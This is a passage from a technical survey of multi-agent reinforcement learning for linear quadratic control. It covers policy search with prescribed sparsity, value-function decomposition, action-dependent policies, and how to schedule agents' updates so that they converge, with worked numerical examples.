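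Learning a model takes much less data in this building. If the air conditioners varied their output at random, with a standard deviation of 1 kilojoule per second around the 9 to 12 they need on such a day, the paper's parameters imply that the temperatures would vary by about 0.35°C. After a single five-hour trial, least squares would estimate the effect of each air conditioner to within about 1%. It would estimate the effects of the temperatures on each other, whose true values are 0.1 and 0.3, with standard errors of at most 0.012. Someone would have to collect the data from all four zones.

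The algorithm also restarts the system 250 times, which is impossible in an occupied building. Li and colleagues use the restarts to simplify the proof and suspect that they matter little.

### Why the search can miss the best gain

A single agent that sees the whole state does not have the problem of stationary points. Fazel and colleagues proved in 2018 that its cost satisfies

$$\mu\,\big(J(K)-J^*\big) \le \lVert\nabla J(K)\rVert^2$$

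for some $\mu > 0$. This property, called gradient dominance, means that a gain with zero gradient must be optimal. With prescribed zeros in the gain it can fail, and the stabilising gains can even form separate sets with unstable ones in between.

A constructed example with two agents shows how. Each agent sees only its own state in the system

$$x_1(t+1) = 1.2\,x_2(t) + u_1(t) + w_1(t), \qquad x_2(t+1) = -1.2\,x_1(t) + u_2(t) + w_2(t).$$

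Without control, the state rotates by 90 degrees and grows by 20% at every step. With gains $K_1$ and $K_2$, the product of the two eigenvalues is $K_1K_2 + 1.44$, which must be below 1 for stability, so one gain must be positive and the other negative. A gradual change in the gains from $(1, -1)$ to $(-1, 1)$ must pass through $K_1 = 0$, where the state grows without limit.

Let the noise have variance 1 and the cost be $x_1^2+x_2^2+1.8\,x_1x_2+u_1^2+u_2^2$.

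| Set of stabilising gains | Best gains in the set | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| $K_1 > 0 > K_2$ | 1.03, −1.03 | 11.7 |
| $K_1 < 0 < K_2$ | −1.065, 1.065 | 21.9 |

A search that begins at $(-1, 1)$ and takes small steps ends at a cost of 21.9, nearly twice the best cost, and the agents cannot tell from what they observe that a better set exists. Feng and Lavaei showed in 2019 that there can be exponentially many such sets. Li and colleagues note that their algorithm explores only the set that contains its starting gain, so this gain strongly affects the result. They leave finding a good one to future work. Agents can start from several gains, but each start requires a full search and another known stabilising gain.

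### When cost-based search finds the global optimum

Furieri and colleagues proved that the search can find the best linear controller when the problem lasts a fixed number of steps and the information structure is quadratically invariant, the condition that makes this controller computable. This setting removes the obstacles in two ways. Every linear controller has a finite cost over a finite run, so the gains cannot fall into separate sets. The agents can also use all their past observations, with a separate gain for each observation at each time, rather than one fixed gain.

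The cost is still not convex in these gains, but it has only one stationary point, which can be proved with the change of variables that makes it convex. The cost also has a local form of gradient dominance, in which the inequality holds on every set of controllers whose cost is below a given limit, with a constant $\mu$ that may shrink as the limit rises. This is enough for the search to reach the global optimum with high probability if the noise is bounded and the steps are small enough. The agents never have to carry out the change of variables. Some problems that are not quadratically invariant also have local gradient dominance.

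In the constructed example, the condition holds if each agent also receives the other's state one step late. Over 30 steps, the two agents then have 1,800 gain entries to learn instead of two. The largest step size that the theorem allows shrinks quadratically as the number of entries grows and as the tolerated loss falls, so the guarantee requires very many trials. The guarantee also doesn't cover a fixed gain on a system that runs indefinitely, which is the case where the separate sets occur.

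### Learning a value function

The methods so far reduce a whole trial to one number, whereas a value function uses the data more fully. For a given gain $K$, let $V(x,u)$ be the expected future cost, relative to the long-run average, if the agents apply $u$ in state $x$ and follow $K$ afterwards. $V$ is usually called the Q-function. In linear quadratic problems it is quadratic, so the agents only have to find its coefficients.

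For one agent with $x(t+1) = x(t)+u(t)+w(t)$, cost $x^2+u^2$ and gain $-0.5$, it is, up to a constant,

$$V(x,u) = 2.667\,x^2 + 3.333\,xu + 2.667\,u^2.$$

Minimising over $u$ gives a better gain, $-0.625$. The value function for that gain leads to $-0.618$, which is optimal to three decimals. The agent can find the coefficients without a model because they satisfy

$$\lambda + V\big(x(t),u(t)\big) = c(t) + E\big[V\big(x(t+1),Kx(t+1)\big)\big],$$

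where $c(t)$ is the observed cost and $\lambda$ is the long-run average cost. Each recorded step gives one noisy linear equation, and least squares combines them. The data may also come from a different gain with exploration noise added, so the agent does not have to apply each gain that it evaluates.

The value function gains coefficients as agents are added. For eight agents with one state and one input each, it has 16 variables and 136 coefficients. *Exploiting inter-agent coupling information for efficient reinforcement learning of cooperative LQR* (Syed and Bai, 2025) reduces this number without approximation when the network allows it. The method gives each agent a value function for its own cost and works out which other agents that function depends on. These are the agents that appear directly in the cost and every agent that can influence one of them, directly or along a chain, through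 the dynamics or through what agents observe.

An agent's gain affects the value functions of all agents whose sets contain that agent, so the agent has to improve their sum. In the paper's direct method, the agent learns this sum as one function. In the indirect method, each agent learns only its own value function and the agents exchange results.

One of the test networks has a leader whose state every follower observes and whose state and input enter every follower's cost. Each follower's value function involves only the leader and itself, but the leader's gain affects all eight agents. The leader must therefore learn a function of all eight in the direct method, whereas no function in the indirect method involves more than two agents. The sample bound grows roughly with the cube of the number of variables, so this factor is 64 times smaller for the indirect method. Part of this reduction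 is lost because the leader adds up eight estimates, and each must be more accurate for the sum to be equally accurate.

These savings depend on the network. In the worst case, both the direct and indirect methods need as many samples as a centralised learner that fits everything together. An agent saves samples only if its set leaves out some agents. In the four-zone building, every temperature eventually affects every other, so each agent's set contains all four zones and the exact decomposition saves no samples.

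In simulations with eight agents, averaged over 20 runs, the indirect method learned fastest and had the lowest cost, followed by the direct method and then the two versions without decomposition. With enough data, all four performed similarly. The method assumes a known coupling pattern, a stabilising gain for collecting data and a shared store of experience. Syed and Bai leave the convergence of the full algorithm to future work. Each agent may use only its own observations, so it cannot move straight to the minimiser as the single agent did above. It takes a gradient step instead, so the search can still stop at a local minimum.

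### Values that depend on states an agent cannot see

A value function may depend on states that an agent does not observe. A shared data store solves this during learning. Without one, agents can use state tracking, in which each agent maintains an estimate of the missing quantities through messages from its neighbours. To track the average of all readings $r_i$, agent $i$ starts with $z_i(0) = r_i(0)$ and applies

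$$z_i(t+1) = \sum_j W_{ij}\,z_j(t) + r_i(t+1) - r_i(t).$$

The first term spreads information through the network, and the last two add the change in the agent's own reading. The estimates always add up to the sum of the readings, so errors do not accumulate. With the building's weights, the combined error settles at no more than twice the combined change in the readings per step. To track a single state variable, the agent that observes it uses $N$ times its value as its reading, and the others use zero.

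Tracked values lag behind the real ones, which biases least squares just as sensor noise does. Tracking therefore works best when the state changes slowly compared with how often agents exchange messages.

*Second-Order MPC-Based Distributed Q-Learning* (Mallick, Airaldi and colleagues, 2025) avoids tracking by using a predictive controller as the value function. At every step, the controller plans several steps ahead with an approximate model, and the plan's predicted cost serves as the value. Neighbouring agents solve the planning problem together by exchanging messages, so no agent needs the joint state. The agents then adjust the planner's model and cost so that its predictions match the costs they observe, which tunes the model for control rather than for predicting the next state.

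Ordinary gradient updates of this kind have to be small. A second-order update also uses curvature, which allows larger steps, but it mixes all the agents' parameters. With one recorded step and a planner whose second derivatives vanish, Mallick and colleagues show that agent $i$ can update its parameters by

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \alpha\,\frac{\delta}{\sigma + \sum_j\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\,g_i.$$

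Here $\delta$ is the prediction error in the value, $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to agent $i$'s own parameters, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\sigma$ is a small positive constant. The agents share only one additional quantity, a sum of one number per agent, which neighbours can compute by averaging. In general, the agents must agree on $T(T+1)/2$ numbers for a batch of $T$ recorded steps, or 55 for ten steps. In simulation, the second-order method learned much faster than the first-order one.

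### Using other agents' inputs

Even a perfect search cannot reach the centralised optimum if an agent's gain has to ignore states that matter. Agents can partly overcome this limit by observing each other's inputs. In the constructed example above, if agent 1 applies $0.1\,x_1$ and agent 2 sees this input before acting, agent 2 can apply $12\,u_1 = 1.2\,x_1$, which cancels the term $-1.2\,x_1$ in its system. The average cost is then 7.0, compared with 11.7 for the best fixed gains on the agents' own states.

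*Action-Dependent Policies for Multi-Agent Linear Quadratic Regulation* (Liu, Jing and Wang, 2026) studies this idea in general. The joint rule is $u = Kx + Lu$, where $L$ contains the gains on other agents' inputs. The agents act in a fixed order and each may use only the inputs of earlier agents, so the rule is not circular. Solving for $u$ gives $u = (I-L)^{-1}Kx$. The combined gain $(I-L)^{-1}K$ can have nonzero entries where $K$ has zeros.

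The paper shows that these rules can represent almost every centralised gain (all but a set of measure zero) if and only if each agent receives at least as many numbers per step, counting states and inputs together, as the joint system has state variables. The first agent in the order receives no inputs, so it must see the whole state. If these rules can represent the optimal centralised gain, one of them achieves the centralised optimum.

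In a test with six agents, the best cost found was 130.068 without using other agents' inputs, 99.083 with six input links, and 92.038, the centralised optimum, with 14 links. The first six links closed about four fifths of the gap to that optimum, and the 15th and last possible link brought no improvement. All of these searches used a known model, and nobody appears to have tested the method with gradients estimated from measured costs.

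The search can also fail because the cost can keep falling while one agent's gain grows without limit. In the constructed example, agent 1's input is almost useless except as a signal of $x_1$ to agent 2. If agent 1 shrinks its gain and agent 2 multiplies the input by a correspondingly larger factor, the cost falls towards 6.95 but never reaches it, because an input of exactly zero would give agent 2 no information.

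Liu and colleagues show that this happens to gradient flow, the continuous version of moving downhill in small steps. In their two-agent example, the best rule that ignores other agents' inputs has a cost of 0.3813. Rules that use those inputs can approach a cost of 0.2404 but not reach it, and the gain on agent 1's input diverges as the cost approaches that limit. When the search was stopped early, the cost was 0.2416, agent 1 applied a gain of only $-0.0122$, and agent 2 multiplied agent 1's input by 22.8. Such a rule would be fragile in practice, since agent 2 would amplify any error in reading that input by the same factor.

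Adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert L\rVert^2$ to the cost ensures that gradient flow always converges to a stationary point of the penalised cost. The lowest penalised cost approaches the best cost with input sharing as $\lambda$ shrinks, and the best cost without input sharing as $\lambda$ grows. In the two-agent example with $\lambda = 0.001$, the lowest penalised cost is 0.2745.

If the centralised optimum is representable and not exceptional, gradient flow also converges without the penalty when it starts close enough to the optimum. It can still fail from farther away, because stabilising rules of this kind can also form separate sets. Inputs must also travel between agents within a single time step, possibly through several agents in turn, so the method suits systems in which messages travel much faster than the dynamics change.

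### Gains produced by a neural network

Fixed gains are also awkward when the communication network changes. In *Policy Gradient with Self-Attention for Model-Free Distributed Nonlinear Multi-Agent Games* (Sebastián, Montijano and colleagues, 2025), each agent computes its input as a weighted sum of the states it can see, and an attention network computes these weights, or gains, from those states. The attention network can handle any number of neighbours with the same number of learned parameters.

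Their linear quadratic test has five agents with one state each, over 30 steps. The learned gains reached the same cost as the best controller under the network's constraints, with or without advance knowledge of the network, but a higher cost than the centralised controller. The cost-based method of Furieri and colleagues also converged quickly to the constrained optimum, but became unstable after 60,000 iterations, which the paper attributes to the method's noisy gradient estimates. The network has no comparable optimality theorem.

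In a second test, seven simulated robots with nonlinear dynamics moved to assigned places without colliding. After 100 training iterations, the network's cost was close to that of a model-based planner, which knew the dynamics and the cost and needed ten iterations. These counts are hard to compare because training and planning iterations involve different work. With four to 15 robots, the average cost, adjusted for the size of the area, stayed between 241 and 308, but collision-avoidance violations became more frequent with more robots.

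### Choosing between a model and direct learning

Whether to learn gains directly depends mainly on what data the agents can share. If they can pool their states and inputs, they should usually estimate a model first. Furieri and colleagues note that direct methods tend to need more samples to reach a controller of equal quality. The difference can be large, as in the building example, where it was five hours against 52 days.

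Instead of using the controllers of the previous section, agents with a model can use it to search for fixed gains in simulation. There they can compute the cost and gradient of any gain exactly, restart as often as they like and try unstable gains safely. They can also start from many different gains, which is the simplest protection against ending up in the wrong set.

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
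|---|---|
| The agents can pool states and inputs | Estimate a model, then search in simulation from several starting gains |
| Influence runs mostly one way through a known network, and agents can share data | Learn local value functions |
| The agents may share only costs, have few gains to tune and can run short trials | Search directly with measured costs |
| The dynamics are clearly nonlinear or the network keeps changing, and a simulator exists | Train a network that produces the gains |

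Direct search on the real system also needs a stabilising starting gain, and the system must not change while the agents learn. Both conditions are easier to meet when the search only refines a gain computed from a rough model. The search then starts close to a good solution, and the agents can use small perturbations that barely disturb normal operation, although these make each cost measurement less informative. Agents can estimate the time needed in advance by measuring the cost several times with the same gain. If these measurements vary by more than the change in cost caused by a perturbation, each trial has to be longer.

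## Scheduling updates so that the learners do not disrupt one another

An agent that searches using measured costs needs the system to stay fixed while it measures. When several agents learn at once, each agent's control rule is part of the system the others measure, so one agent's update can change the others' measurements. Agents that share one model mostly avoid this problem, because each computes every agent's gain from the same estimate and they only have to switch gains at the same step. Agents that learn separately also have to settle which of them may change its gain, when, and by how much.

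### What each agent faces

Suppose that every agent $j$ other than $i$ applies $u_j = K_jx$. Agent $i$ then faces

$$x(t+1) = A^{(i)}x(t) + B_iu_i(t) + w(t), \qquad A^{(i)} = A + \sum_{j\neq i}B_jK_j.$$

Nonstationarity is the change in $A^{(i)}$ over time. When the other agents change their gains by $\Delta K_j$, $A^{(i)}$ changes by $\sum_{j\neq i}B_j\Delta K_j$, so agent $i$'s estimates from older data are out of date.

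When agents share a cost, a change in one agent's gain also changes the effective cost for the others. If the shared cost contains no products of different agents' inputs, agent $i$'s effective state cost matrix is $Q + \sum_{j\neq i}K_j'R_jK_j$, because a larger state makes the other agents use larger inputs. In the two-agent example $x(t+1) = x(t)+u_1(t)+u_2(t)+w(t)$ with cost $x^2+u_1^2+u_2^2$, changing agent 2's gain from $-0.366$ to $-0.6$ raises agent 1's effective cost on $x^2$ from 1.134 to 1.36. Together with the smaller coefficient on $x$ in agent 1's effective dynamics, this moves agent 1's best gain from $-0.366$ to $-0.237$.

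If the other agents' rules have memory, even the size of the system can change. *Best Response Convergence for Zero-sum Stochastic Dynamic Games* (2025) studies two players with opposed costs and different partial observations. A best reply to a controller with memory has to track that memory, so each reply is larger than the one before. With $n$ state variables, the minimising player's internal state has $(2k-1)n$ entries in round $k$, or 76 entries in the tenth round when $n=4$.

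### Correcting the same error at the same time

A constructed one-step problem shows what goes wrong when everybody adapts at once. The state starts at 1, and each of $N$ agents adds its gain $k_i$ to it. The agents share the cost

$$\Big(1+\sum_i k_i\Big)^2 + r\sum_i k_i^2,$$

where $r$ is the price of effort. Setting the derivative with respect to $k_i$ to zero gives agent $i$'s best reply to the others:

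$$k_i = -\frac{1+\sum_{j\neq i}k_j}{1+r}.$$

If all agents start from the same gain $k$ and reply simultaneously, they all move to

$$k' = -\frac{1+(N-1)k}{1+r}.$$

The joint optimum, $k^* = -1/(N+r)$, is the only gain that this rule leaves unchanged. Subtracting it from both sides gives

$$k'-k^* = -\frac{N-1}{1+r}\,(k-k^*).$$

Every round therefore flips the sign of the error and multiplies its size by $(N-1)/(1+r)$. The agents converge exactly when this factor is below 1, that is, when

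$$N < 2+r.$$

Two agents always converge, but three converge only if $r > 1$ and ten only if $r > 8$. The risk of divergence is greatest when the penalty on inputs is small, because each agent then tries to remove almost the whole error by itself.

Two agents with $r = 0.01$ go from 0 to $-0.990$ and then to $-0.010$, while the optimum is $-0.498$. Each round removes only 1% of the error, so reducing the error a hundredfold takes more than 460 rounds. During the early rounds the cost stays near 1, about the same as if the agents did nothing, while the best cost is 0.005.

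Three agents with $r = 0.1$ diverge. The table compares simultaneous replies with replies one agent at a time.

| Step | Gain of every agent, simultaneous | Cost | Gains when agents take turns | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.909 | 3.23 | −0.909, 0, 0 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.744 | 10.6 | −0.909, −0.083, 0 | 0.083 |
| 3 | −2.26 | 35.0 | −0.909, −0.083, −0.008 | 0.083 |
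| Optimum | −0.323 | 0.032 | −0.323 each | 0.032 |

Simultaneous replies can also destroy stability in a system that keeps running. Suppose three agents control $x(t+1) = x(t)+u_1(t)+u_2(t)+u_3(t)+w(t)$ with cost $x^2 + 0.1(u_1^2+u_2^2+u_3^2)$, and all start with gains of zero. Each agent's best reply is a gain of $-0.916$, which alone would bring the state close to zero in a single step, but all three gains together multiply the state by $-1.75$ at every step.

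The problem is milder when inputs are penalized more heavily. In the two-agent example, which penalizes input and state equally, simultaneous best replies starting from zero give $-0.618$, $-0.227$, $-0.451$ and $-0.318$, approaching $-0.366$.

### Taking turns

When agents share a cost and take turns choosing their best response to the others, no update can raise that cost. The one-step cost is strictly convex, so the agents reach the joint optimum for any $N$ and any positive $r$. In other problems they may stop at a point where no agent can lower the cost alone, such as the best linear pair of policies in Witsenhausen's problem.

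A round of turn-taking among $N$ agents takes $N$ measurement periods, and $N-1$ agents wait during each one. Turn-taking also spreads the effort across the agents slowly. In the table, the first agent takes on nearly all the effort, and the others relieve it a little at each turn. After 30 turns the cost is 0.036, still 12% above the optimum.

*Policy Iteration for Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (Handwerker, Thömmes and colleagues, 2026) proves that the system stays stable when agents with different costs update one at a time. The model runs in continuous time, with known dynamics and noise that grows with the state and the inputs. At each turn, one player evaluates its cost under everyone's current gains and improves its own gain. Its cost cannot rise, and because that cost puts a positive weight on every state, a finite cost implies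 a stable system. This guarantee does not extend to simultaneous updates.

Convergence is less certain, since an improvement for one player can make another worse off. Handwerker and colleagues identify equilibria near which turn-taking converges at least as fast as simultaneous updating. They also show that with three or more players, the order of turns can determine whether the players converge, even when they start near an equilibrium. Order matters here because 1–2–3 and 1–3–2 are different cycles, whereas reversing the order of two players only changes who starts.

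### Moving only part of the way

Agents can keep updating simultaneously if each moves only a fraction $\eta$ of the way to its best reply. In the one-step problem, a round then multiplies the common error by

$$1-\eta\,\frac{N+r}{1+r},$$

so the agents converge when $\eta < 2(1+r)/(N+r)$. For three agents and $r = 0.1$, the limit is 0.71. The choice $\eta = 1/N$ is always safe, and here it brings the agents to $-0.303$ in one step and $-0.321$ in two. The agents have to know $N$, or an upper bound on it. If only one of a hundred agents is in fact learning, it still covers just 1% of the distance per round.

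*SLS-BRD* (2024) proves that such averaged replies converge in dynamic games if the best-reply map never moves two starting points farther apart. The three-agent problem violates that condition because its map increases the distance by a factor of 1.82, and averaging works there only because the error changes sign every round. The guarantee may also fail when agents compute their best replies only approximately, as learners always do.

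Gradient steps on a shared cost follow the same logic. Each agent's gradient with respect to its own gain is one part of the gradient of a single function, so a small simultaneous step lowers the shared cost. The cost-based algorithm of Li and colleagues relies on this. In the one-step problem, the step size must stay below $1/(N+r)$. If the agents use half that limit, the common error vanishes in one step, but differences between their gains shrink only by a fraction $r/(N+r)$ per step. With $r = 0.1$, these differences take about 21 steps to halve for three agents and about 700 for a hundred.

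Barakat and colleagues analyse simultaneous gradient steps on a shared cost that may change over time. They measure how much any one agent could gain by changing its rule alone, and bound the average square of that gap by a constant times

$$\frac{1}{T}\big(\text{initial cost} + \text{total change in the cost function} + \text{total change in the disturbance}\big).$$

If the costs and disturbances settle down, the bound goes to zero. Under independent random noise it does not, because the disturbance changes by about the same amount on average at every step, so the sum of these changes grows in proportion to $T$. The agents also need the gradient of the shared cost at everyone's current rules, which requires far more information than each agent's own observations.

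### Holding rules fixed while everyone measures

So far each agent has known its best reply. A learner has to find it from data, and the data come from a single system only if the other agents keep their rules fixed while it collects them. The agents can do this by dividing time into phases, keeping their rules fixed during each phase and all updating at the end.

In *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021) build such a method for agents that see the full state and their own actions and costs, but not the others' actions. The sets of states and actions are finite. Within a phase, each agent faces a fixed problem and learns the value of each action in each state. It uses these values to find its best replies, then discards the values before the next phase. The agents need a common clock but exchange no messages.

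Fixed phases alone do not prevent cycling. In the paper's example, two agents each choose option 1 or 2. For one choice of numbers, each agent's cost is 1 if both choose option 1, 2 if they differ, and $-1$ if both choose option 2. If they start with different options, each agent switches to match the other, so they differ again, and the cycle never ends. Inertia breaks the cycle by making an agent that would otherwise switch do so only with some probability. If that probability is one half, exactly one agent switches in each phase with probability one half, so the cycle ends after two phases on average.

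However, the pair then settles half of the time on option 1, where neither agent can improve by switching alone, although both would do better with option 2. Yongacoglu and colleagues therefore make each agent compare its latest cost with its lowest cost in a window of recent phases. An agent tries random rules often if its latest cost is above this benchmark and rarely otherwise. If the phases and windows are long enough, and agents that meet the benchmark experiment rarely enough, the team ends up using a jointly optimal rule with probability as close to 1 as desired.

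Satisfied agents may have to experiment extremely rarely. With ten states and three actions, each agent has 59,049 possible rules. Suppose two agents experiment in half of the phases when dissatisfied. For the team to be optimal 90% of the time, the formula in the proof then limits them to experimenting in about one phase in a hundred billion when satisfied. The formula is a worst-case guarantee that assumes perfect knowledge of best replies, and it does not carry over to linear systems, where gains vary continuously.

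*Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (2021) also uses stages to keep each agent's environment fixed, in teams whose agents see only the state and their own actions. The agents reach an approximate equilibrium within order $1/\varepsilon^4$ episodes, meaning that no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own policy.

Agents that pool their data need few policy updates. In *An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games*, the players change their gains only when the determinant of the data matrix has doubled since the last update. With two states and one input per player, that means about 80 updates in a million steps. Both gains come from one estimated model that uses both players' inputs, so neither player responds to an outdated policy of the other.

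### Slow and fast learners

Agents can also learn at different speeds. A slow agent changes its gain rarely, and a fast agent adapts fully between changes. The fast agent then faces an almost fixed system, and the slow agent evaluates each of its gains after the fast agent has responded.

Updating one agent faster than the other works well for a team in the one-step problem with two agents and $r = 0.01$. The fast agent settles at $k_2 = -(1+k_1)/(1+r)$. The slow agent minimises the shared cost given this reply and reaches the joint optimum, $k_1 = -0.498$, without the hundreds of rounds that simultaneous replies need.

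If each agent is penalized only for its own effort, the slow agent can exploit the fact that the fast agent adapts to it. The slow agent's best choice is now $-0.010$, and the fast agent has to respond with $-0.980$.

| Outcome with separate effort costs | Slow agent's cost | Fast agent's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, both at −0.498 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Slow agent anticipates the reply | 0.0001 | 0.0097 |

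The slow agent does almost no work because its partner will make up the difference. Choosing different update speeds for stability can therefore change how the agents divide the work.

When the two players' costs are exactly opposed, the leader has no advantage at a saddle point because the order of choice does not matter there. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) proves that leader–follower gradient methods converge globally in this case. The convergence is quadratic if the leader also uses curvature. The paper stresses that the two gains must jointly keep the system stable at every update.

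### When gradient learners circle an equilibrium

When each agent has its own cost, small steps no longer guarantee progress. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that share a linear system and simultaneously follow the gradients of their own costs. The paper shows that the gradients are all zero exactly at the equilibria of the game, so the agents can converge only to an equilibrium, but they may not converge at all.

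A constructed example shows why. Near an equilibrium at zero, let the agents' gradients be

$$g_1 = k_1 + 2k_2, \qquad g_2 = 2k_1 + k_2.$$

If either agent stays at zero, zero is the other's best choice. Suppose instead that they start at $k_1 = 0.1$ and $k_2 = -0.1$. The gradients are $-0.1$ and $0.1$, so a step of size 0.1 takes them to $0.11$ and $-0.11$. Each agent's deviation gives the other a reason to deviate further, so the pair moves away from the equilibrium.

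The general test uses the eigenvalues of the matrix of derivatives of all the gradients with respect to all the gains, taken at the equilibrium. In the example they are 3 and $-1$. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that if some eigenvalues have negative real parts and all the others have positive ones, the equilibrium is a saddle point of the learning process. Gradient learners that start at random near such an equilibrium fail to converge to it with probability one, however small their steps. The result requires that the cost matrices are positive definite, that the random starting states vary in every direction, and that at least one agent can stabilise the system alone.

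To see how common such games are, they sampled games with two state variables and two players, each with one input. Player 1 cares mostly about the second state variable and player 2 mostly about the first. For each setting of the costs and inputs, they drew 1,000 matrices $A$ with entries between 0 and 1. Depending on the setting, between 0% and 25% of the games had a saddle-point equilibrium. When player 2's input had no direct effect on the first state variable, the share was at least 5% for every cost setting tested. When they varied that effect at one fixed cost setting, they found no such game. These two results are hard to reconcile, because the range of effects in the second experiment includes zero.

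In two of these games, the players started within 0.25 of the equilibrium gains and used a step size of 0.05. The gains moved away and settled into a repeating cycle whose average over time was not the equilibrium. One of the two games has eigenvalues of 10.88, 2.02, $-0.21$ and $-0.06$. Along the third eigenvector, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.0105, so it grows tenfold in about 220 steps. An engineer could easily mistake the early part of such a run for convergence.

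These percentages describe one family of small games and are not an estimate for practical systems. The result still rules out a general guarantee of convergence, even with exact gradients and no noise. Better gradient estimates would not help, because the learners would only follow the same path more closely. Mazumdar and colleagues note that two players with exactly opposed costs cannot have saddle points of this kind, so gradient learning always converges locally for them.

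### Games close to having one objective

The strongest positive results concern potential games, in which a single function changes by the same amount as an agent's cost whenever any one agent changes its rule. Independent gradient steps then act like joint descent on that function. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) restates the known result that independent learners using natural gradients, which rescale each step to the geometry of the rules, converge to an equilibrium in exact potential games with a constant learning rate.

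The one-step problem is a potential game even if each agent's objective penalizes only its own effort, because agent 1 cannot change agent 2's effort penalty. This no longer holds over several steps, because agent 1's input changes the next state and therefore agent 2's future effort, which only agent 2's objective penalizes.

*On Linear Quadratic Potential Games* (Hosseinirad, Salizzoni and colleagues, 2023) shows that a game between two agents that both see one shared state over a fixed number of steps is a potential game only if the agents' costs are identical at every stage after the first, including the penalty each incurs for the other's input. This corrects earlier claims that agents with a common state cost and separate effort costs always form a potential game. The class of potential games is much larger if each agent has its own system and sees only its own state.

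Plank and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games*, prove convergence in this second setting. Each agent steers its own state in continuous time over a fixed period, using only that state, and its cost depends on everyone's states. They allow games that are only close to potential games. If $Q^i_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$'s cost puts on the product of states $i$ and $j$, the distance from a potential game depends on

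$$C_Q = \max_i\sum_{j\neq i}\big|Q^i_{ij}-Q^j_{ji}\big|.$$

When $C_Q = 0$, the two agents in every pair put equal weight on their relation to each other, and independent gradient learning converges to an equilibrium from any start. The error shrinks by a constant factor per iteration, and the total work grows linearly with $N$. When $C_Q > 0$, the agents converge at the same kind of rate to an approximate equilibrium, with an error proportional to $C_Q$. These results also require a convex potential function.

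For example, suppose two vehicles have penalties $\omega_{12}(x_1-x_2)^2$ and $\omega_{21}(x_1-x_2)^2$ on the distance between them. With weights of 1 and 0.8, $C_Q$ is 0.2. If nine followers each have a penalty on their distance from a leader, and the leader has no such penalty, $C_Q$ is 9 and the guarantee is weak.

In this model no agent's input affects another agent's state, so $A^{(i)}$ stays fixed and the only nonstationarity comes from the costs. The theorem therefore does not conflict with the cycles that Mazumdar and colleagues found, which arise when players' inputs affect the same state.

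### Regret without a schedule

In the method of Barakat and colleagues, every agent updates at every step, without phases or turns, even when agents with different costs act on one shared state. Each agent treats the others' inputs as part of the disturbance. The method handles arbitrary bounded disturbances, so it works even though the other agents keep changing their rules. This gives the bounds of order $N^2\sqrt T$ and $N\sqrt T$ described earlier. Even a single agent faces a lower bound of order $\sqrt T$, but it is not known whether the dependence on $N$ is necessary.

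The method requires known dynamics because agent $i$ computes the disturbance as $x(t+1) - Ax(t) - B_iu_i(t)$. If $A$ were wrong, the result would include part of the effect of $x(t)$ on $x(t+1)$. Barakat and colleagues leave unknown dynamics to future work.

The $N\sqrt T$ bound requires the agents' initial gains to stabilise the system together, which designing them separately does not ensure. For example, in the system $x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t)+u_1(t)+u_2(t)$, a gain of $-1.2$ by either agent alone brings the state to zero in one step. If both agents apply it, the state is multiplied by $-1.2$ at every step, so it diverges. Someone therefore has to coordinate the gains in advance. The $N^2\sqrt T$ bound requires only that each gain stabilise the system on its own, but it also assumes that every agent's inputs stay bounded, which such gains do not guarantee.

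Low regret is also a weaker guarantee here than in a team, because the comparison holds the other agents' inputs fixed. Those agents react to the state, so a different rule for agent $i$ would have changed their inputs. All agents can have low regret even if their feedback rules do not form an equilibrium.

### Learning a shared system without seeing the others

*Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* drops the assumption that the dynamics are known. Each player sees only the shared state and its own inputs, and has its own discounted cost. It holds its gain fixed for an epoch, fits a model to that epoch's data alone, and then computes the best gain for that model. The estimate approaches $A^{(i)}$, so the new gain is approximately the player's best reply to the gains the others used in the last epoch. The players' learning is therefore a noisy version of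 simultaneous best replies.

The noisy replies converge to the equilibrium under the condition that decided the one-step problem. One round of exact replies must bring the gains closer to the equilibrium by at least a factor $\zeta < 1$, wherever they start within the allowed range. If epochs grow by a factor $\lambda$, the players complete about $\ln t/\ln\lambda$ updates by time $t$, which leaves an error of order

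$$\zeta^{\ln t/\ln\lambda} = t^{\ln\zeta/\ln\lambda}.$$

Estimation and exploration add errors of order $t^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, when the exploration noise shrinks at the best rate for a single agent. The slower of the two rates determines the outcome.

The usual choice of doubling the epoch length each time can therefore be a poor one. If $\zeta = 0.95$ and $\lambda = 2$, the error shrinks like $t^{-0.074}$, and halving it takes a run almost 12,000 times longer. With $\lambda = 1.1$, the error shrinks like $t^{-1/4}$, and halving it takes a run 16 times longer. Shorter epochs suit games in which the players need many rounds of replies.

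The players need not know that others exist, but the theorem assumes that their epochs follow the same basic schedule, with the same $\lambda$ and only bounded differences in timing. It also assumes that every allowed combination of gains keeps the system stable.

The paper tests the method on firms that sell the same product. The market price is the shared state and adjusts gradually to the total quantity on sale. With two firms and settings that meet the assumptions, the error in the gains fell roughly as $t^{-1/4}$, as predicted. Each run had 130 updates and about 720 million steps.

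Two further experiments, with 200 runs each, each drop a different assumption. With four firms, the equilibrium is unstable under best replies, and all runs ended in a cycle between two sets of gains, consistent with the overshooting in the one-step problem. With two firms whose allowed gains can destabilise the price, the price grew without limit in 52% of the runs and the firms reached the equilibrium in the other 48%.

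Publishing the total quantity on sale let two firms reach 1% accuracy about six times faster. Each firm could then separate the price dynamics from its competitor's behaviour and learn from the competitor's exploration noise as well as its own. The paper has no proof of this speed-up.

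## Reducing what must be estimated when there are many agents

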